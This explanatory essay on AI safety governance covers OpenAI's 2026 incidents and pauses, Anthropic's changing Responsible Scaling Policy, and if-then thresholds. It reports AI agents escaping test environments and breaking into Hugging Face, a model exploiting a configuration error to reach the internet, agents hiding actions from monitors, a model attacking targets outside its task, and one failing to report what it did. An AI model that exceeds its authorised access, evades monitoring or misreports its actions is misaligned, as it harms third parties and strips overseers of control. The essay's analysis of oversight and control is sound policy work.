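Whether a company can undo a release depends on how it released the model. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall GPT-2, because anyone could download and copy it. Even a model on a company's own servers gets harder to withdraw once businesses have built products around it.

The British philosopher David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised decision-makers to choose options that would be easy to correct later, rather than rely on better forecasts, which he did not think would solve the dilemma. Iterative deployment helps by revealing effects early, but it can also make later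 changes harder, because every release creates more customers who depend on AI.

Understanding a mistake takes time. OpenAI launched GPT-6 on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 75 days later. If its staff had needed 90 days to find the cause of a failure in GPT-6, they would have launched GPT-6.2 without knowing whether it had the same flaw.

The policy scholar Yehezkel Dror raised a related objection to Lindblom in 1964. He argued that small steps are adequate only if current policy is broadly satisfactory, and if the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. These conditions usually hold for a tax authority from one year to the next, but an AI developer can't count on them because a release that looks like a routine update may contain a model with new abilities.

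### OpenAI's incidents and pauses in 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best available test of these ideas, and one episode that year went much as the company would have hoped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a few staff tried a model that could work on a task for a long time. They saw failures that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access. It used the failures to write new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

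The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), the agents escaped their isolated environment during a large cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had not yet released the models involved.

OpenAI slowed down in response. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said the slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and had people attack them to look for weaknesses. It also cited the rapid progress of its own research as a reason. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 27 August. A week later, OpenAI began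 a gradual release of its new flagship, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026).

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was still training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, says the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Late that month it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done.

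Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded in some cases, using previously unknown software flaws. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The statement does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

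OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, this time without live internet access. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of the model it had shelved. It also agreed to give four outside groups access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

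### Whether the method worked

OpenAI can fairly claim that it learned from its mistakes and stopped when it needed to. It had relied heavily on isolated test environments, but after July it concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models. It paused training twice within a few months and withheld a finished product while competing closely with Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company saying that the September pause had a "real competitive cost". Shelving GPT-6.1 is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's claim, because the company found the fault before any customer had the model.

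California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sees the same events as a failure. The state sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but critics can see a problem without accepting his account of OpenAI's culture. Iterative deployment is supposed to reveal dangers through the release of fairly weak systems, but in July a test of unreleased models harmed another company, which had not agreed to take part.

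The table applies the conditions for trial and error to each case.

| Case | Did OpenAI see the mistake in time? | Could it undo the mistake? | Did it understand the cause before the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | It watched for misuse and found little | No, once people had downloaded the model | Largely, because each version was a larger copy of the last |
| Long-running model, 2026 | Its tests missed the failures, but staff saw them in limited use | Yes, by suspending access | It wrote new tests before restoring access |
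| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, the agents had already entered the company's systems | Only partly | Not fully, since another model got past its restrictions in September |
| Internet access, September 2026 | Only after the model had got online, but OpenAI contained it | Mostly, because the access was limited | It fixed the flaws it found in 11 days, but may have missed others |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, before release | Yes, by not releasing it | Outsiders can't yet tell |

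OpenAI did best when it limited who could use a model and could switch the model off, and worst when it assumed that a test was isolated from the outside world. The lesson is that evaluations and training runs can themselves do harm, so they need the same careful preparation as releases. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access applies this lesson, but it helps less after training, because staff who use a new model for their own work often need to give it access to the internet and to company systems.

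The number of organisations affected also suggests that OpenAI was slow to notice some of its mistakes. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), says the company has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI would not have needed such a broad review if it had noticed all of these incidents when they happened.

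METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported in October that an outside review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions hidden from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

The events of 2026 support learning by experiment, but not OpenAI's older assumption that the serious risks begin with release. They don't yet show whether the company is learning fast enough. A count of incidents wouldn't show this either, because it rises when agents do more work and when monitoring improves. OpenAI could help by publishing the number of incidents per million hours of agent work, sorted by severity. If the rate of serious incidents fell while the models became more capable, the company would have good evidence that its method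 was working.

### Pachocki's argument for caution

Some of the doubts come from inside OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. According to the Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*, he starts from the idea that developers grow AI more than they design it. They repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, which produces a system too complex for them to understand fully. He argues that nobody should assume AI will follow human principles by default, because this process is very different from the one that produced human minds.

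Based on results inside OpenAI, Pachocki strongly expects progress to continue at its present speed until AI systems drive much of their own development. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

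He says the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is defence, because people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). But he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. A developer that builds a model for defence still has to control it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a cybersecurity evaluation.

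Pachocki says OpenAI will, on its own, hold back further scaling when necessary, but he doesn't think that will be enough. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. OpenAI would benefit from rules that also slowed its rivals, which is a reason for some scepticism. But OpenAI is about to seek money from public investors, so it gains little by announcing that nobody can safely continue at full speed.

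His argument is strongest about the time available for learning. Fortune (2026) reports that on the day his essay appeared, OpenAI also announced that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, the same month it announced its slowdown in training. Agents had taken over so much routine troubleshooting that several teams had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with it. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

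Suppose a developer runs one major experiment a month and needs three months to trace a serious failure. It will start about three more experiments before it knows what went wrong. If AI agents let it run four a month but the investigation still takes three months, it will start about 12. To still start only three, it would have to finish the investigation in about three weeks or leave some of its new research capacity unused.

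## Promising in advance what to do if a danger appears

For the worst dangers, several AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. They commit in advance because some failures are too serious to learn from after the fact. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, for example, withdrawing the model wouldn't undo the harm.

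### The parts of an if-then commitment

Anthropic's promise about chemical and biological weapons, as it stood in early 2025, had the five parts that such a commitment needs:

- **Threshold:** a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make such a weapon.
- **Test:** Anthropic checks what its models know and can do in this field at least every six months.
- **Safeguard:** filters block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security makes it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
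- **Deadline:** the safeguards must be working before Anthropic releases the model.
- **Decision-maker:** the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

A company makes such a promise early because keeping it will become more expensive. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and its annualised revenue was about $100 million at the end of that year. A pause costing a tenth of a year's revenue would have cost about $10 million then and $8 billion in October 2026. Anthropic now also has public shareholders. Legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) worry that the share price could influence decisions such as whether to delay a risky model.

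An AI company can promise in advance what it will do if a danger appears, but its management can later break that promise unless someone outside management can enforce it. Ulysses guarded against changing his mind by having his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, with orders to ignore him if he begged for release.

### How flood planners use triggers

Flood planners also make conditional plans. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) developed a method for this and tried it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The planner lists the available measures and works out the conditions under which each would no longer be good enough. A sea wall, for example, might be adequate until the sea rises 50 centimetres. The planner then maps which measures could follow which, and chooses a first step that keeps good later steps available. The planner also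 picks signposts to monitor and sets a trigger for each, the reading at which work on the next measure must begin.

The sea wall's limit is a water level rather than a date, so people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on the plan. If the sea rises faster, the next step comes sooner.

Britain's Environment Agency uses a plan like this for the tidal Thames. In *Thames Estuary 2100* (2012), it planned for about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise this century but prepared options for up to 2.7 metres. It tracks ten indicators, including the sea level, the condition of the flood walls and how often it closes the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London. In 2023 the agency moved its deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the date for deciding how to upgrade or replace the barrier, which gives builders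 until 2070 to finish.

AI developers have a harder job than the Environment Agency, which can read the water level from a gauge. A developer has to infer a model's abilities from tests that may miss some of them. Its own research also increases the danger, and it can lose customers to rivals when it pauses to build safeguards.

### When work has to start

Safeguards take time to build, so the trigger has to be well below the danger level. If the safeguards take L months and the measured capability doubles every D months, work must start at

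danger level × 2^(−L/D)

If the safeguards take nine months to prepare and the capability doubles every four months, work on them must start when the capability reaches 2^(−9/4), or about one-fifth, of the danger level. At METR's fastest doubling time of 89 days, work must start at about one-eighth. If the danger level is the ability to carry out software attacks that would take a skilled person 160 hours, the developer should start when the AI can carry out attacks that would take that person about 34 hours in the first case and 19 in the second.

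A developer that waited until its model was halfway to the danger level would have only four months before reaching it at the slower rate. The safeguards would be ready five months too late, when the model was at 2.4 times the danger level.

Gaps between tests make this worse, because a model can cross the trigger the day after a test and nobody will notice until the next one. The developer has to add that gap to the nine months.

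| Time between tests | Start work at, if capability doubles every 4 months | Start work at, if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous testing | 21% of the danger level | 12% |
| 3 months | 13% | 6% |
| 6 months | 7% | 3% |

If progress slows, a developer with a trigger this low will have paid for safeguards years before it needs them. It can reduce the waste by designing the safeguards at a low trigger and installing them at a higher one, much as the Environment Agency decides on a barrier long before it pays to build it.

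Anthropic included a safety margin in its first policy. It planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and better training methods, and to set the alarm at one-sixth of the danger level. A model just below the alarm level could then increase its effective compute fourfold before the next test and still need another 1.5-fold increase to become dangerous.

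The arithmetic was sound, but in an October 2024 review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict capabilities that far ahead with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions. It had also completed one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushing them. By the calculation above, the longer interval calls for a much lower trigger.

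### What Anthropic wanted from its policy

Anthropic calls its set of if-then commitments the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

When Anthropic (2026) replaced this system in February 2026, it listed four effects it had hoped the system would have. Staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. Other companies would copy the policy, and governments might later turn it into law. When a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade everyone else that the danger was real. By the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone, governments would be ready to help.

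The first two largely happened. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic developed better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and began using them in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its revision, thinks the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a policy like this. Many departments had to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and a written requirement gave them a reason to do so. He is less sure that the result was worth so much of the company's attention.

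OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. They say such frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Even the successful part of the policy changed just before it took effect. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard had to protect against. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been sensible, but it made the standard easier to meet.

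### Why the thresholds were hard to use

Anthropic's thresholds didn't persuade other people as it had hoped, because the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a written test doesn't show that a model could help a novice make a weapon in a real laboratory, so Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was high either.

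It tried to settle the question by supporting a large laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out before the trial ended, which is another example of the trigger problem. If models' skill in biology doubled every four months, a nine-month trial would describe a model about one-fifth as capable as the newest one. A clear result could still have set a useful lower limit on how much newer models help, since they are unlikely to be less helpful than the one tested.

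One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully replace an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do so, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

When in doubt, Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. That rule is reasonable when safeguards are manageable, as the ASL-3 ones were, but it works less well when the next safeguard could stop the company from operating. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which concluded that the highest level of security, against the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky believed that even the next level of the old policy would have required a pause of perhaps several years, or security strict enough to have a similar effect.

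Anthropic had expected governments to take the danger seriously by this point. It said that policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that federal discussion of safety had made little progress.

### What happened to the pause pledge

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The table, based mainly on Williams and Freund's comparison, shows how that promise and its exceptions changed.

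| Version | If Anthropic can't provide the safeguards | What rivals' behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It pauses | It may loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It pauses | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
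| 3.0, February 2026 | It makes no promise to pause, but publishes its assessment of the risk and its reasons for going ahead | It adopts the strongest safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It says explicitly that it is free to pause whenever it thinks it should | No significant change |

Version 3.0 did not weaken any safeguard already in use. Anthropic promised to keep at least the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did, and to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. It moved the more demanding measures, including protection against theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

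Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and the latest version listed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, from 8 July. Under version 3.2, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. This gives them some influence over how Anthropic judges its own models, but they can still stop a release only through the board.

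### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

On the day version 3.0 came out, Karnofsky defended the change in a long essay. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has an interest in defending it. He also helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023.

He says a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal. METR's original proposal allowed for exceptions if rivals rushed ahead, and he had hoped that company policies would lead to regulation. But he concedes that the first version gave too strong an impression that Anthropic would stop on its own.

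His main argument is that promises a company can't keep distort its judgement. If Anthropic's staff had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a "yes" would stop the company for two years, they would have a strong reason to find that it hadn't. People will work on safety to meet a difficult but achievable goal, but if the goal is impossible they will argue about definitions. He adds that if Anthropic paused alone today, it would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people.

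Critics reply that many people had understood the policy as a real restraint. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Others said people had made career decisions because of the pledge. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned, not to remove the promise to stop. They argued that Anthropic had never committed itself to anything if it could change the policy whenever its leaders disliked the result.

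Karnofsky answered that a first attempt at a new kind of policy was always likely to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. The critic's account of his own conversations gives at least one such example, though outsiders can't check it.

The critics also dispute the idea that responsible developers must keep up with reckless ones. They argue that a company is cautious only if it acts cautiously, so one that matches an incautious rival's speed has stopped being cautious. This objection is strongest if the company takes the same risks as its rival, and weaker if it moves at the same speed with better safeguards, as Anthropic says it does.

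The old exceptions support part of Karnofsky's case, because they made the pledge conditional from the start. But Anthropic didn't use them. Under METR's proposal, a developer that used such an exception was supposed to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. By rewriting the policy first, Anthropic avoided having to say that. Karnofsky replies that this would have been false, because he doesn't think the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was high in February 2026. Even so, critics lost the public warning that using an exception later would have required.

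Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last option because keeping the exception would have tempted the company to argue that each model added little risk. But they think a pause would have been a credible warning, and they doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would get as much attention. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances.

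Anthropic was entitled to change a voluntary policy, and it explained the change openly. But it had benefited for more than two years from a reputation for having promised to stop. By Karnofsky's own account, that reputation implied a stronger commitment than the company intended. It is fair to call the change a broken promise, given what the public had been told, even if the policy's detailed terms were weaker.

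### The first big threshold under the new policy

Less than nine months later, Anthropic reached its threshold for AI that speeds up its own development, which would have been very expensive under the old policy. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a single model can meet the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects twice as much progress in a year as it would otherwise make, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

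Anthropic changed its assessment twice in 15 days as it prepared to sell shares. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 9 November it published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold on its own. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

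Even a numerical threshold is hard to apply. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97, which no available test can distinguish from 2. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

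Anthropic had also changed the definition of its AI research threshold that year. In April it clarified that the threshold meant faster progress in AI capabilities, not more productive researchers, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the threshold among those updated by August. The clearer definition is an improvement, but outsiders find it harder to judge a company against a standard that has recently changed.

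Anthropic was right to use forecasts. If it had waited for proof from finished models, the trigger would have come after the research that produced them was over, which is too late by the calculation above. But METR says Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, so the public can't check the basis for the decision.

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the current policy, it plans to keep records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and pursue ambitious security research. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the old policy to mean that models at about this level would need protection against theft by states. Anthropic would probably have had to stop, invoke the exception or rewrite the policy. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*,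 which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic is considering another revision, this time to preserve human control over the development of its models.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, which has two main levels of danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

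OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would be Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

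The gap between High and Critical was about seven months. If OpenAI had started building the Critical safeguards when it declared the High level, and they had taken nine months to build, the safeguards would have been about two months late.

Like Anthropic with its ASL-3 safeguards, OpenAI acted before it was sure. It also stated publicly that the model had crossed the more serious threshold, the kind of admission Karnofsky feared a strict policy would discourage. But OpenAI believed it could meet its requirements within weeks and still sell the model. The episode shows that a company will admit to crossing a threshold when the consequences are manageable, but not what OpenAI would do if the only safe course was to withhold a model for two years.

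Astra's safeguards matter a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), it attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. Filters on customers' requests are a poor defence against this because the customer hasn't asked for anything harmful, so OpenAI also needs to monitor what the model does.

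Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, and it would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A promise that depends on what rivals do can solve a problem that a company can't solve alone. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both take time over safety, and 1 if both rush. If only one takes the time, it gains nothing and its rival gains 4. Whatever the other does, each gains more by rushing, so both rush and end up with 1. If each could promise to take the time if the other did, and could check that the other was keeping its promise, both would gain 3.

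Conditional promises don't help if a rival would rather race. A developer in second place might gain more from racing than from a joint slowdown that keeps it there. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders are in this position and would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. It is also hard to check whether rivals are keeping their promises, because a company can't easily find out what safeguards they use or how capable their unreleased models are.

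A policy's starting point also affects what happens if every developer adopts it. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy started with strong safeguards and allowed the company to weaken them if a rival did not match them. If every developer had adopted this rule, all would have started with strong safeguards and none would have had a reason to weaken them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and will do more if others do. If every developer adopts this rule, they could all stay at the lower level, each waiting for someone else. The promise to match better safeguards only partly solves this, because some company still has to go first, and Anthropic need not follow if the cost is higher.

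Amodei proposed a solution in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and the industry to agree on the pace of AI development, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, the one step a company can take without its rivals. Evaluators inside several companies could also provide the checks that conditional promises need.

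When Anthropic published its prospectus a month later, Mowshowitz concluded that the company would not slow down alone and that everything beyond the evaluators would have to apply across the industry. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that the prospectus warned investors that Anthropic's safeguards might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. But the founders also told investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of AI capabilities, especially when AI itself is speeding up that growth, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

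Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's failures, alongside its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including strict filters on biology, a delay to Claude Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

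In November Anthropic slowed down without waiting for anyone. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company moved the start of its next frontier model's training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and transferred more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 27% in six weeks, and if it doubles every 89 days, it grows about 39%. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so the delay is a real sacrifice, though far smaller than the pause of perhaps years that Karnofsky thought the old policy could have required.

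The delay weakens the claim that Anthropic will never act alone. It doesn't restore the pledge, because Anthropic chose the delay's length and conditions after the fact, and nothing obliges it to delay again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that laws should create that obligation. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself and controls on the overall pace. Under his plan, regulators could block the training or internal use of a model as well as its release, so a company could no longer change the rule when it became inconvenient.

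Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is an if-then commitment that specifies a safeguard, stopping, but no threshold, test or deadline, and the company's own leaders would have to decide. NPR reports that if the trustees objected, all seven founders together with a majority of shareholder votes could dissolve the Trust.

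## Reviewing the strategy and judging whether a change was justified

A company can describe almost any change of strategy as a response to new evidence, even one it wanted to make anyway. Outsiders can check the claim only if the company wrote down beforehand what it had decided and what would change its mind.

### Keeping a record of the decision

A written record of what managers expected is more reliable than their memory. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. They later asked the students to recall their answers, and reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) that the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Managers who rely on memory will probably also overestimate how closely events matched their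 expectations.

The hypothetical developer that is deciding in December 2026 whether to hire 100 people to check AI research could write a record like this:

- We will hire 100 reviewers at $40 million a year. We considered hiring 40 and rejected it.
- We assume that agents will do much more of our research by 2029, and that managers will let reviewers stop work.
- By the end of 2027, we expect agents to succeed at half of day-long research tasks (70% likely), at least 90 reviewers to be trained (80%), and reviewers to have stopped at least one project (60%).
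- We will reopen the decision on 1 June 2027, before we send the second half of the job offers, or earlier if a major government leaves safety talks.
- The finance chief, who did not propose the hiring, will lead the review.

The review date matters because a review is worth most just before the next payment that the company can't take back.

The developer can grade its forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Suppose the agents improve as expected and reviewers stop a project, but the developer trains only 60 reviewers. The three scores are 0.18, 0.32 and 1.28, for an average of 0.59. Three forecasts are too few to show that the managers forecast badly, but the hiring forecast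 scored by far the worst, so the review should start there.

Managers should judge the decision separately from its result. If people still do most of the research in 2029 and no common rules apply, 80 of the reviewers will have nothing to do. Managers who had given that outcome a 25% chance may have decided well and been unlucky. If they had given it a 2% chance, they should find out why they were so confident it wouldn't happen.

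### Why people stick with their own failing choices

Even when there is a good record of a decision, the person who made it may be the wrong one to review it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play the finance executive of a company with falling earnings. Some chose which of two divisions should receive an extra $10 million for research, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. All then saw five years of results showing that the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two.

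The students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Psychologists call this tendency to put more money into a failing choice when it was one's own "escalation of commitment".

Later evidence is mixed. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with 365 people and found no effect of responsibility. Participants gave more to the division that was doing better. But the researchers left out a step in which Staw's responsible students wrote a short justification of their first choice, because they thought it could distort the result by making the choice easier to remember. According to Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual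 and Group Decision Making*, researchers believed that people escalate to justify their earlier actions. If so, the replication removed part of the cause. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

Experienced people can also do the reverse. Garland (1990) asked petroleum geologists to assess a drilling venture, and the more dry wells had already been drilled, the less willing they were to fund another. A dry well is harder to explain away than a division's poor results, which can have many causes. This may explain some of the conflicting findings, and it is a reason to agree in advance on what will count as failure.

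Leaders may also benefit personally from sticking with a failing strategy. In experiments with 3,888 people, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the course*, found that observers trusted decision-makers who stuck with a failing course more than those who abandoned it, and gave them 29% more money. A chief executive who drops a failing strategy may therefore lose investors' confidence, even if the decision is right.

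One remedy is to have someone other than the original decision-maker make the later decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this idea in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*). At an AI company, the executive who argued for a data centre could present the case for extending the contract, but should not have the deciding vote.

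### What good forecasters do between reviews

A review once or twice a year leaves long gaps, so the people responsible for a plan also need to update its forecasts as news arrives. The best evidence on how to update forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead and which won a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed 515 of the project's forecasters on 481 questions about world politics. Participants could change their probabilities at any time until a question closed.

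Forecasters who updated often and in small steps were the most accurate. A typical untrained forecaster made 1.7 forecasts per question, moved by 20 percentage points at each change and had a Brier score of 0.36. With other habits equal, someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question or moved by only 10 points at a time would score about 0.33. Either gain is modest, roughly equivalent to always giving the correct answer 59% instead of 58%. The top 2% of participants, once the project had put them into teams, made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points on average.

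Small updates seem to be mostly a sign of forecasting skill rather than a cause of it. Forecasters who made them had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates 20% to 30% larger, the final scores improved by 0.3%. A planner who deliberately halves every change would therefore gain nothing. But forecasters who updated often started out no more accurate than others and finished more accurate, which suggests that revisiting their forecasts helped them.

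The project also randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training on base rates, conflicting sources and how to respond to new information. The researchers reported in Scientific American that the trained group made smaller and more frequent updates. The training also improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% in each season.

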